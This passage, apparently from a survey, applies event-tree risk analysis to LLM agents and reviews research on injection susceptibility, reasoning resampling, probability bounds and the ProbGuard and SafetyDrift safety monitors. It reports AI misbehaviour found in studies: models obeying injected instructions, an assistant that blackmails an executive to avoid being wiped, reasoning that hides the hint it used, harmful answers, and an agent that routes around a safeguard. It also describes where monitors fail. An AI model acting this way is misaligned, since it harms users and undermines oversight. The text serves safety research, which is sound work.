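| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | banking | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | banking and team chat | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| SmolLM3-3B | banking and team chat | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, the starting state almost completely determines the outcome. The model sometimes obeys and sometimes doesn't from only 7% of states, so an event tree could sort the states into dangerous and safe ones and would hardly need to branch again. When the model reasons before it acts, that share rises to 28%.

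The combined figure of 0.62 probably makes the outcome look more settled than it is within most kinds of task. With reasoning, V was 0.66 for banking, 0.47 for team chat, 0.46 for office work and 0.35 for travel. The combined figure is higher than most of these because it also includes differences between the four kinds of task. For example, the reasoning agent obeyed in 67% of the team chat runs but only 6% of the office ones.

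Results for one model don't carry over to another. SmolLM3-3B's outcomes were mostly open in both modes, and reasoning made Qwen3-8B obey less often but made Nemotron and Gemini obey more often. The wording of the attack also mattered. When Qwen3-8B reasoned on the banking tasks, V was 0.66 if the injection was written to look like a message from the user. It was 0.88 if the injection told the agent to ignore all previous instructions, although the agent reasoned for about as long. Jia and colleagues suggest that the agent has more to consider when both requests seem to come from the user, but they haven't tested this explanation. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, and all except Qwen3-8B started from situations that Qwen3-8B had created.

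If the reasoning decides the outcome, a single decisive sentence might serve as the branch point. Jia and colleagues looked for the moment of decision in 33 banking states from which Qwen3-8B's outcomes varied. They cut each run's reasoning at 30%, 50% and 70% of its length and sampled four continuations from each cut, for a total of 4,872 across all settings. The first 30% of the reasoning fixed 0.36 of the variance that the starting state had left open, rising to 0.55 at the halfway point and 0.62 at 70%. So the decision formed gradually, and more than a third of that variance was still open at 70%. For Qwen3-14B, the shares were 0.30, 0.32 and 0.66, which suggests that part of its decision came late.

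### Rerunning the reasoning from every sentence

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used much smaller steps in *Thought Branches*, branching at every sentence of a model's reasoning. In their main scenario, an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models, and reran the model 100 times from every sentence. They then compared how the runs ended when the model kept a sentence and when it wrote something different in its place.

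A deleted idea often comes back a few sentences later, so the simple comparison made all types of sentence seem about equally important. The team therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. After this correction, sentences that laid out a plan, such as one proposing an email that threatens to expose the affair, stood out as more important. Sentences about the assistant's own survival had almost no effect, although a reader might have picked them as the turning point.

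A second experiment found no turning point. The team gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, and selected 40 cases in which the hint worked but the model's reasoning never mentioned it. They then copied the first few sentences of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint, sampled 100 answers, and repeated this with more and more sentences. The share of wrong answers usually rose gradually over the whole reasoning text. An event tree has no good place to branch when every sentence shifts the odds a little.

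The method also takes a lot of compute, as Macar and colleagues acknowledge. Mapping 100 sentences of reasoning takes 10,000 reruns. If an agent wrote that much before each of 50 tool calls, mapping a single trajectory would take half a million reruns, many of which would have to carry out most of the task.

### Finding the decisive points in advance

Decisive branch points exist, but they were rare in Shen and colleagues' search tasks. Elsewhere, the decision was spread over many sentences. A tree also requires the analyst to know where to branch before running the agent, as a reactor analyst knows that a relief valve will matter.

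An analyst can name some of the branch points beforehand. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a safety test for agents, marks the step where risky information enters a run from the user or the environment, and the agent's first relevant action afterwards. "The agent reads a web page written by a stranger" could be a branch point in the same way as "the pressure reaches the valve's limit". But *AURA-Eval* marks these steps in finished runs whose outcome is already known. Predicting which web pages will lead to trouble is much harder. Jia and colleagues trained classifiers on other tasks to recognize dangerous starting states. Given a run that obeyed the injected instructions and one that didn't, the classifiers ranked the pair correctly 64% to 80% of the time. Rerunning the agent from the same states ranked the pair correctly 83% to 99% of the time.

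High entropy, which means the model spreads its probability over several actions, may also mark an important fork. Shen and colleagues found that a randomly chosen decisive point had higher entropy than a randomly chosen unimportant one about 71% of the time.

That is good enough to make training more efficient. Their method beat a standard one while learning from 72% fewer actions. But a safety analysis that relied on it would miss many of the decisive points. In *AlphaDiana*'s comparison, long wrong answers had unusually low entropy under some harnesses and higher entropy than correct answers under another.

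Reading the agent's reasoning doesn't reliably fill the gap. In one of Jia and colleagues' banking runs, the injected instruction was to change the account password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had searched for last month's bill and concluded that the user's message was unclear, but it hadn't mentioned a password. It went on to change the password in the original run and in all four continuations from that point.

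Some decisive steps also look harmless because they act through later ones. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that a step can have almost no direct effect and still have a large total effect, because it changes what the agent chooses later. Moving the photographs into a temporary folder is such a step. To discover that it matters, the analyst would have to follow many continuations to the end, which is already a form of sampling.

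Entropy is least useful for rare accidents. Yang and colleagues describe a model that gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another, which leads to a very different outcome, a probability of 0.01. The branching factor there is about 1.06. If the likely token begins a command that empties the cache and the unlikely one begins a command that deletes the photographs, an analyst who branches only where entropy is high will miss the branch that leads to the deletion of the photographs.

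## What is lost when an agent's unlikely branches are cut?

A probability cutoff removes branches like the 1% branch in which the agent deletes the photographs. Reactor analysts can accept this because they add up the probability of every branch they dropped and check that the total is small. An analyst can calculate the same total for an agent's tree, but over a long run it may come close to 1.

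### What a truncated tree guarantees

The range that holds for a reactor tree also holds for an agent's. Let F be the total probability of the paths that the software followed to a failure, S the total for paths that it followed to a safe end, and T the truncated mass. The three add up to 1, and

F ≤ P(failure) ≤ F + T

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models. Its program builds a tree of the responses a model could give to one prompt, and the paper proves that the range is valid at every stage of the search. Splitting a branch leaves the range unchanged, because the probabilities of the continuations add up to the probability of the branch. Reaching the end of a response moves some probability out of T and into F or S, which narrows the range. The analyst can therefore stop at any time and still have a valid range, though it may be too wide to be useful.

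In their toy example, a user asks a model to list the files in a folder, and any answer containing `rm`, `chmod` or `/etc/passwd` counts as a failure. The model starts with `ls` 60% of the time, `echo` 15%, `rm` 12%, and something else 13%. With a probability cutoff of 0.08, the program stops after eight forward passes, each of which calculates the model's probabilities for the next token. By then it has found safe answers with a total probability of 0.58 and one failure, `rm -rf /home`, with a probability of 0.09. The other 0.33 is unresolved, so the model fails between 9% and 42% of the time.

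The range is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. BEAVER needs the model's probability for every possible next token, which outsiders can't get for a model they reach through an API. An agent's tree would also need a probability for every result the agent might read. A file listing is predictable, but it is hard to see how anyone could assign reliable probabilities to what a web search will return.

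### Fifty steps with a hundred alternatives

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps. At each step, its usual action has a probability of 0.9, and 100 alternatives have a probability of 0.001 each. (The probabilities are invented, but the length is realistic for a coding task.) A path that departs from the usual action k times has the probability

P(path) = 0.001ᵏ × 0.9⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

| Departures on the path | Number of paths | Probability of each path | Total probability | Running total |
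|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 5,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 12.25 million | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| 3 | 19.6 billion | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 13.9% | 25.0% |
| 4 or more | about 10^100 | below 10⁻¹⁴ | 75.0% | 100% |

A cutoff of 10⁻⁶ keeps 5,001 paths, which hold 3.4% of the probability. If none of them ends in a failure, the analyst learns only that the agent's failure rate is between 0% and 96.6%. Keeping every path with two departures would add about 12 million paths and raise the probability covered to only 11%. To show that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs, the analyst would have to follow every path with up to 14 departures, about 10⁴⁰ paths in all.

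The same cutoff kept 99.989% of the probability in the ten-component system, using only 56 paths. Part of the difference is that the agent departs from its usual action five times in an average run, while that system averages 0.1 failures. But the number of alternatives matters more. If the agent had a single alternative with a probability of 0.1 at each step, about 21,000 paths would hold 25% of the probability. With 100 unlikely alternatives, the same 25% is spread over almost 20 billion paths.

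Yang and colleagues use an effective tree size, exp(H), which reduces the same comparison to one number per system. The ten-component system is about as uncertain as a choice between 1.75 equally likely paths, while the agent's figure is about 10^17.

A more predictable agent would be much easier to analyze. If the usual action had a probability of 0.99 and ten alternatives had a probability of 0.001 each, the same cutoff would keep 501 paths that together account for 91% of the probability. The missing 9% would still be far more than anyone would accept as the chance of losing their photographs.

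### Cutoffs on real models

Cutoffs are routine in reactor work. More than 60% of the world's nuclear power plants have licences for RiskSpectrum PSA, a program that solves fault trees and event trees. According to *Various Ways to Quantify BDMPs* (2020), a paper on reliability software, an appropriate cutoff is important for making such models efficient while keeping the effect of what it discards acceptable.

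The tests on language models described here use short texts rather than agents. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) cut unlikely branches at each token. Their program keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a set threshold or their number reaches a limit, and sends the rest to an end state. In one test, it continued the phrase "The player won because" by only five tokens, with a threshold of 80% and a limit of 15 tokens at each step. For Mistral-7B, the tree had about 255,000 states and took over 13 hours to build and check.

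The program calculated a 0.0365 probability that the text leaned toward male terms. That figure is exact for the reduced tree, but it is only a lower limit for the model. If each step keeps only 80% of the probability, five steps keep 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the cut branches hold the other 67%. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from 0.0365 to about 0.7.

Wadhwa and colleagues show that a cutoff can work well when there are few plausible answers. They asked five models to complete email addresses in at most 16 tokens. Each prompt needed only 15 to 26 forward passes on average, and the average width of the range was at most 0.043.

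Their other two tasks, completing code and continuing toxic text, allowed 32 tokens and were harder. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Cutoff | Width of range, code | Forward passes, code | Width of range, toxic text | Forward passes, toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.393 | 219 | 0.268 | 82 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.247 | 1,161 | 0.224 | 561 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.153 | 6,126 | 0.178 | 4,068 |

On the code task, lowering the cutoff by a factor of 100 took 28 times as many forward passes and still left more than a third of the width. If that pace continued, reaching a width of 0.01 would take roughly 80 million forward passes per prompt for a 32-token response. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search space grows very rapidly as responses get longer.

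Harmless behaviour can also split into many small branches. In a test of reasoning models, 301 of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's reasoning texts included a decision to refuse a request for toxic text. BEAVER could certify the answer that followed as safe in only one of those cases, because a refusal can be worded in many ways and each wording's probability was below the cutoff. An agent's tree would have the same problem if every harmless way of clearing a cache were a separate branch.

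### Why harm may be among the dropped branches

The paths that survive the cutoff are a poor sample of what the agent does. In the 50-step example, each contains at most one unusual action. Suppose the agent loses the photographs only if it moves them into a temporary folder at one step and empties the temporary folders at a later one, and both actions are among the 100 alternatives. These actions could occur at 1,225 pairs of steps, each with a probability of one in a million. The agent therefore loses the photographs in about one run in 800, but in none of the 5,001 surviving paths.

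Safety training also tends to make harmful responses unlikely without making them impossible. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests, such as for help writing a deceptive email to obtain people's banking details. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always output its most likely token, but to 74.0% at least once when 10,000 answers were sampled for each request. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

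An automatic judge labelled the answers, and some of the rare hits may be its mistakes. A judge that flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would wrongly flag 63% of the requests. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge is more reliable than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Even rare harmful answers matter at scale, because a model that responds harmfully once in a million queries does so about once a day if it receives a million queries a day, as Angell and colleagues point out.

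In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) found that a model gave a harmful response to a question about explosives when its answer began with a single odd token, "IAA". This token had a low probability but was consistently among the model's ten most likely.

Some of the danger is also in the likely branches. Mehta's agents often got questions wrong on their usual path, and a cutoff would keep those failures in the tree.

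### Top-p decoding also drops unlikely tokens

Many language models already run with a cutoff of their own. In top-p decoding, the software keeps the smallest set of most probable next tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, such as 0.9. It then rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and samples one token. Yang and colleagues measured their branching factors with top-p decoding.

If the deployed agent uses top-p decoding, it can never produce the excluded tokens, so an analyst can leave them out of the tree without losing anything. But if only the analyst uses top-p, the tree describes a different agent. Top-p also hides this error by rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, so the tree doesn't show how much probability was cut. BEAVER can use the same kind of filter to save work, but it counts the excluded probability as unresolved.

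Top-p decoding doesn't remove every rare action. If a command consists of six tokens with a probability of 0.3 each, the command's probability is about 0.0007. With p = 0.9, top-p can't exclude any of the six, since the tokens ranked above each one have a combined probability of at most 0.7.

### Following the most probable branches first

BEAVER always expands the most probable unfinished branch, and Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order can resolve every branch above a given cutoff in fewer forward passes. The proof relies on the fact that a path's probability never rises as the path gets longer. Every branch above the cutoff therefore extends branches that are also above it, so the program can reach them all without expanding any branch below it.

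For the 50-step agent, resolving every run with a probability above 10⁻⁶ means expanding 122,550 partial runs, even in the best order, and the resolved runs account for only 3.4% of the probability. Each partial run might also need its own copy of the machine to carry out the next command.

The proof concerns reaching a cutoff, which isn't quite the same as getting the narrowest range. An alternative rule that favoured areas where the program had already found violations settled 21 more of 300 code prompts for Qwen3-4B, using 30% more forward passes. This gain is modest and far short of what a 50-step run would require.

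### Cutting by consequence

An analyst could keep an unlikely branch if it might be catastrophic. Similarly, Nazeri and colleagues rank branches by their probability multiplied by a harmfulness score. To build the score, they compare the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to a prompt. A branch scores higher if the model's internal activity on it points in the harmful direction. A separate checker decides whether the text is actually harmful, so a bad score wastes time but can't produce a false lower limit.

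The researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B how to make an explosive, and it gave no harmful answer when they sampled it normally. Those samples put the upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer at about 5%. With the same budget of about 1,000 tokens, the guided search proved that the probability was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. A harmful answer is therefore possible, but these results don't show where between the two limits its probability lies.

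Wadhwa and colleagues compared their own implementation of this method with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task, looking for prompts on which a model fails more than 10% of the time. On toxic text from Gemma-3-12B, their implementation identified 20 such prompts and BEAVER identified 47. BEAVER also did better in the other three comparisons. But a harmfulness score should help least when failures are that common, and the test provides little evidence about failures that happen once in a million runs.

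Using this method on an agent would require a score that detects danger before the damage is done. A checker that detects only damage would pass the step that moves the photographs into a temporary folder. The method also assumes that a harmful response stays harmful whatever follows, which is true of deleting the only copy of a file.

It may be easier to recognize when nothing can go wrong any more. If the harness takes away the agent's permission to delete or overwrite files, every later branch is safe from that kind of failure, and the analyst can add the whole group to S without simulating it. Neupane and colleagues use this idea outside AI, in a program that stops following a path once the answer to the analyst's question can no longer change. In one experiment, this made the model of the genetic switch almost 20% smaller without losing precision. Applying the idea to agents is only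 a suggestion, and it depends on restrictions that the agent can't get around.

### Merging branches and following entropy

Merging addresses the cause of the problem by combining many small branches into a few large ones. When two paths lead to the same state, Neupane and colleagues' program adds their probabilities, which can raise the state's probability back above the cutoff. This helps explain how lower cutoffs could narrow the range for the genetic switch, which was nearly useless at first, to between 0.9917 and 0.9918. A state of the switch consists of a few molecule counts, so different paths often reach the same state. An agent's paths would hardly ever do so unless the analyst had a rule for treating different histories as equivalent.

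Entropy could guide the search instead, as in SIMPRA, whose scheduler prioritises branches with uncertain outcomes. In the 50-step example, the entropy of the agent's next action is the same at every step, so it doesn't help to choose between branches. The scheduler would have to use the entropy of the final outcome, and estimating that for an agent requires running each branch to the end many times.

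Rare failures would still be easy to miss. Nejad and colleagues want the scheduler to avoid areas already known to lead to a single end state. For a reactor or a satellite, engineering knowledge can identify those areas. For an agent, the evidence would be a set of earlier runs, and if a branch fails once in 1,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance that 100 runs will all end safely. The scheduler would then treat the branch as safe and stop exploring it.

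### Proving danger with an incomplete tree

A tree with poor coverage can still show that an agent is dangerous. If failures on the surviving paths have a total probability of 2%, the agent fails at least 2% of the time, whatever the total probability of the cut branches. On the toxicity task, BEAVER used fewer forward passes than a program that sampled responses and certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky.

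The comparison somewhat favors the tree, because the sampling program added up the probabilities of the different responses it had seen and so needed to cover a large share of all possible responses, as a tree does. An analyst who counts how many sampled responses are toxic doesn't need that coverage, but gets a statistical estimate instead of a guaranteed range.

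## Can open-ended actions be grouped into a few classes?

An analyst who wants to protect the photographs doesn't need to know which command the agent typed, only where the photographs are afterwards. In the 50-step example, the agent loses them if it moves them into a temporary folder and later empties the temporary folders. Three classes are enough to follow this: the photographs are in place, in a temporary folder, or gone. At each step, they pass from the first class to the second with a probability of 0.001, and from the second to the third with the same probability. Nothing else the agent does changes the class. The probability of a loss within 50 steps is then

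P(gone) = 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.001 × 0.999⁴⁹ ≈ 0.0012

or roughly one run in 800. The calculation with three classes finds the loss that the truncated tree missed, because it adds up all the paths at once, however unlikely each of them is.

A state abstraction is a rule that assigns many detailed situations to a few classes. An analyst might use one because an agent can type practically anything, but may have only a few possible effects on what the user cares about. Classifying actions by their effects also helps with scripts, because the analyst can run `cleanup.py` on a copy of the disk and see which files are missing instead of working it out from the command.

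Real runs look more regular when an analyst ignores the details. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) replaces each message in a run with a label for the type of action, such as "search" or "edit", and treats all moments that follow the same type of action as one state. The resulting models had between 7 and 43 states across twelve datasets. In one dataset, 2,000 runs of a coding agent followed 1,730 different paths, yet the model had only 25 states. On every dataset, the models could replay at least 99.7% of the steps in runs not used to build them.

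The model is small partly because the method always produces one state per type of action plus a starting state. Cho and colleagues say it would stop being compact for agents with many more types of action. The method also drops nearly every transition that appears only once in the data, which is where a rare accident would be. How well a run fits the model does not predict whether the agent succeeds. Given one failed run and one successful run, the fit picks out the failed one about half the time, which is no better than chance. A classifier that also used measurements from each state, such as message lengths and error rates, picked out the failed run up to 94% of the time.

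### When merging is exact

The three-class calculation assumes that the photographs' history doesn't matter. Once they are in a temporary folder, the chance of losing them is 0.001 per step, however they got there. The assumption that the next class depends only on the present one is called the Markov property, and a model with this property is a Markov chain.

*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* restates a theorem that says when merging preserves this property. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) gives it for any chain and any way of dividing its situations into classes. For every pair of classes A and B,

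P(next class is B | x) must be the same for every situation x in class A.

The paper's example is a made-up country where each day is sunny, rainy or snowy. The chance of sun tomorrow is the same after a rainy day as after a snowy one, so a forecaster can merge rain and snow into "bad weather" and still predict sun equally well.

An agent's situation x includes the text it has read as well as the state of the disk. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that in half of the runs with photographs in a temporary folder, the agent has forgotten about them and has a 10% chance per step of emptying the folder. In the other half, the agent has made a note to leave the folder alone and never empties it. A Markov chain that merges these runs into one class applies their average initial risk, 5%, at every step, so it predicts a loss within 20 steps in 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of them. The true figure is half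 of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 44%. The chain is right about the first step but overestimates the risk after that, because the agent has made the note in a growing share of the runs that still have their photographs.

Merging usually does some damage of this kind. *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes that it typically destroys the Markov property, and calls the exceptions "lumpable". How much damage is tolerable depends on how rare the failure is. If the true probabilities of the next class never differ from the merged ones by more than a total of δ, the error after h steps is at most

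1 − (1 − δ)ʰ

For δ = 0.01 and 50 steps, this is 39%. To guarantee a failure probability to within one in 10,000, δ would have to be about two in a million. This is the worst case, and in practice errors may partly cancel out. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) derives bounds for merged chains in general, but calculating them requires the transition probabilities of the full chain, which nobody has for an agent.

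### Predicting when a household agent becomes unsafe

ProbGuard is a safety monitor built on a state abstraction. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, describe a household robot that starts boiling water and then leaves to fetch a parcel. The safety rule is that it mustn't be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on. Three yes-or-no questions, which they call predicates, capture what matters:

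- Is the stove on?
- Is the agent in the kitchen?
- Has the time limit passed?

Each combination of answers is a class, so three yes-or-no predicates give at most eight classes, and an expert rules out the impossible ones. ProbGuard then records many runs, assigns each moment to a class and counts how often one class follows another. In the paper's example, the agent is in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times. The stove is on in the next class in 31 of those cases, which gives a probability of 16.85%.

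A transition that never occurs in the recorded runs would get a probability of zero, even if it is possible. To avoid this, ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation of every possible transition, a technique called smoothing:

P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of moves from class i to class j, nᵢ is the total number of moves out of i, and kᵢ is the number of classes that an expert considers reachable from i. However, smoothing can determine the estimated probability of a rare event. If the recorded runs contain 30 moves out of a class, none of them to the unsafe class, and four classes are considered reachable, including the unsafe one, the estimated probability of a move to the unsafe class is 1/34, or 2.9%, whether the true probability is one in a hundred or one in a million.

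Once it has the transition probabilities, ProbGuard calculates R(i), the probability of ever reaching an unsafe class from class i:

R(i) = Σⱼ P(j | i) R(j), with R = 1 for unsafe classes

When the probability of staying safe, 1 − R(i), drops below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt containing the safety rule, the current situation and the reason for concern.

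Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini:

| Response to a predicted violation | Safety threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
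| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The warning works best overall because it prevents about two thirds of the unsafe runs and preserves four fifths of the completed tasks. The strictest setting prevents far more unsafe runs, but mostly because it stops the agent from finishing any task.

This is good evidence that a few well-chosen classes can help prevent accidents, but much weaker evidence that the probabilities are accurate. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs. They calculate that guaranteeing the probability to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and 100,000 runs. They also tested ProbGuard on a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model, where a threshold of 0.7 raised a false alarm in every safe scenario. They add that the guarantee covers only errors from having too little data. It doesn't cover errors from classes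 that leave out something important.

Experts had to choose those classes. Cho and colleagues ran their own version of ProbGuard on five sets of agent runs, using the type of action as the class instead of hand-made predicates. With the best of 20 settings for each set, it could tell failed runs from successful ones only 53% to 72% of the time. For the agent clearing a disk, an expert might ask whether the only copy of a photograph is in a folder the agent is likely to empty, and whether the agent has read the note about "old_stuff". But every extra question can double the number of classes, so ten questions allow 1,024, most of which would hardly ever appear in 30 runs.

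ProbGuard learns the chain from runs without a monitor, so the chain may also fail to describe how an agent responds to one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies. In one of them, a safeguard blocked 94% of an agent's unsafe actions, but in most settings the agent still completed fewer than 5% of its tasks both safely and correctly, because it found other unsafe routes.

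### Five levels of risk

SafetyDrift uses a coarser abstraction for office and computer tasks. In *SAFETYDRIFT* (2026), Dhodapkar and Pishori describe an agent's situation by three things:

- the most sensitive data it has seen (five levels, from none to passwords and other credentials)
- the most powerful tool it has used (four levels, from reading files to using the network)
- whether its actions can be undone (three levels)

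That makes 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 states. Twelve rules then group them into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. For example, an agent that has seen credentials is at the elevated level, and if it has also used the network in a way that can't be undone, it is at the violated level. The values recorded for data and tools never decrease, so the current state reflects some of the agent's history.

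The researchers ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks and collected 357 traces of 2 to 25 steps each. From 285 of these, they estimated the probability of moving from one level to another in a single step:

| From | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
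| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If P is this table written as a matrix, the probability of a violation within h steps of level i is the entry in row i and the "violated" column of Pʰ. Over two steps from the mild level, an agent can violate at once, stay mild and then violate, or become elevated and then violate:

0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.235

Higher powers do the same for longer stretches. The whole calculation takes almost no time, however many different commands the agent could have used.

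For the monitor, the researchers estimated a separate matrix for each of four task categories. The monitor raised an alarm when the predicted risk was too high. On the remaining 72 traces, it detected 94.7% of violations (36 of 38), on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe traces (4 of 34). A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of safe traces.

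### Where the five levels go wrong

Task category explains most of that success. Across all 357 traces, agents committed violations in 100 of 100 research and communication tasks, 80 of 100 data-handling tasks, and only 6 of 157 system administration and debugging tasks. A monitor that ignored the agent's behaviour and flagged every task in the first two categories would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe traces (11.7%). It would perform about as well as the Markov chain and raise the alarm before the agent's first step. The test therefore provides little evidence that the chain distinguishes dangerous runs from safe ones within the same category of task.

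The chain also fails a statistical test of the Markov property, the hypothesis that the next level depends only on the present one (p < 0.001). Dhodapkar and Pishori compared models that predict the next level from the last one, two or three levels, and their accuracy was 75.3%, 81.6% and 83.6%. They kept the one-level model because a monitor that remembered two levels caught the same share of violations with the same rate of false alarms. That choice is reasonable for a monitor but would be riskier for estimating the probability of a rare accident.

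Accuracy at predicting the next level is also a poor measure of how good the classes are, because a model with only one class would always be right. When the researchers removed data exposure from the description, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 80.9%, although the model could no longer distinguish credentials from public data.

When all the tasks share one matrix, the risk levels are in the wrong order. An agent at the mild level has a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5% at the critical level. Mild situations are more common in research and communication tasks, where the chance from that level is 85.1%, while critical ones occur in every category. In the technical tasks, the chance is below 5% from any level. The merged "mild" class therefore contains situations with very different chances of a later violation, which the merging condition forbids. But Dhodapkar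 and Pishori report that within each category, a higher level means a higher risk.

According to the model, every agent will eventually commit a violation, because every level leads, directly or through others, to the violated level, no level leads back down, and there is no "task finished" state in which a run can end safely. From the critical level, the chance of avoiding a violation for h steps is 0.93ʰ, which shrinks toward zero as h grows. Real agents stop when they have finished, as the two researchers acknowledge, and 171 of the 357 runs ended without a violation. If an agent at the critical level had a 7% chance per step of a violation and an equal chance of finishing safely, it would commit a violation in half of the runs. Leaving out the safe ending is a serious error for an event tree, which has to assign each run to an end state.

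Even the violations are uncertain, because the labels depend on which tools the agent used and not on what it did with them. If an agent reads customer records and then emails a properly anonymized summary, its actions may be labeled a leak. Every use of the command line gets the same risk, whether the agent lists a folder or erases it.

The rules also reflect their designers' main concern, which was leaked data. A violation requires the agent to have used the network, so an agent that permanently deleted family photographs without going online would reach "critical" at most. An analyst could add rules for deletion, but would first have to anticipate that harm.

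### Grouping by meaning

If nobody can write the classes in advance, an analyst could run the model many times and group the outputs that mean the same thing. Baldonado, Bonomo-Braberman and Braberman (2025), in *Towards a Probabilistic Framework for Analyzing and Improving LLM-Enabled Software*, did this for a model that translates descriptions of computer programs into formal specifications. They ran it 30 times on each of 62 descriptions and used a solver program to check which specifications were logically equivalent. Each group of equivalent outputs is a meaning class, and its share of the 30 runs estimates its probability.

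For 46 of the 62 descriptions, the correct class was the most common and accounted for at least half of the runs. But the 30 runs for one description fell into 20 different classes, so grouping by meaning doesn't guarantee a small tree.

Baldonado and colleagues suggest extending the idea to agents by giving each class of equivalent actions a probability based on the history so far, but they haven't tested this. Agents would be harder to analyze because no solver can decide whether two arbitrary actions are equivalent. Grouping actions by meaning isn't quite right either. "Empty the temporary folders" means the same thing in every run, but it is harmless in one and destroys the photographs in another. Clearing the package cache and compressing old logs mean different things, but a tree that only tracks what happens to the photographs could merge them.

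### A branch for everything else

Any list of classes may leave something out, so a complete tree needs an "other" branch. An expert's estimate of that branch's probability is likely to be too low. The psychology paper *Fault trees* found that people were "quite insensitive" to what was missing from a diagram of possible faults. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, write that when someone removes branches from such a diagram, people don't move all of the missing probability to "all other".

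*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will belong to a class not seen before. The estimate is the share of observations so far that belong to a class seen exactly once. If 12 of 1,000 runs each contain a type of failure that occurs in no other run, the estimated chance that the next run will contain a new type is about 1.2%. The method works because many one-off observations suggest that more new classes will appear.

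The observations have to be independent, so an analyst should count runs, not steps. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) shows how the estimate can fail when they are not independent. If a process picks an item from an enormous list, repeats it two or three times, and then picks another, the next item has never appeared before about 40% of the time. But every item appears at least twice, except perhaps at the two ends of the record, so the Good–Turing estimate of this probability is close to zero. An agent that retries each command two or three times would produce a similar record.

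Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a version that lets testers check the estimate after every run and stop when it is low enough. It works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the next run won't reveal a new type of failure. After each run, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(u − X)

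where u is the probability that the testers want to rule out, λ is the size of the bet (between 0 and 1), and X is 1 if the run reveals a new type of failure and 0 if it doesn't. As long as the chance of a new type is u or more, the gambler can't expect to gain. The probability of ever reaching 20 dollars is then at most one in 20, so a gambler who does reach 20 dollars gives the testers 95% confidence that the chance is now below u. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, because nearly every failure is new at first and an early bet would lose most of the money.

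The team tested it on records of real coding sessions, in which a language model had identified the failures and software had sorted them into 538 categories. It needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new category was below 10%. Showing that the chance was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs, even if the gambler bet the maximum from the first run and never saw a new category.

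An analyst can treat such a limit like the truncated mass and add all of it to the probability of the known failures. This gives an upper limit on the total probability of failure without identifying the unknown failures. But the limit holds only for the kinds of task that the testers sampled. Li and colleagues can correct for a different mix of tasks if they know exactly how it differs, but this is hard to know for an agent's future users.

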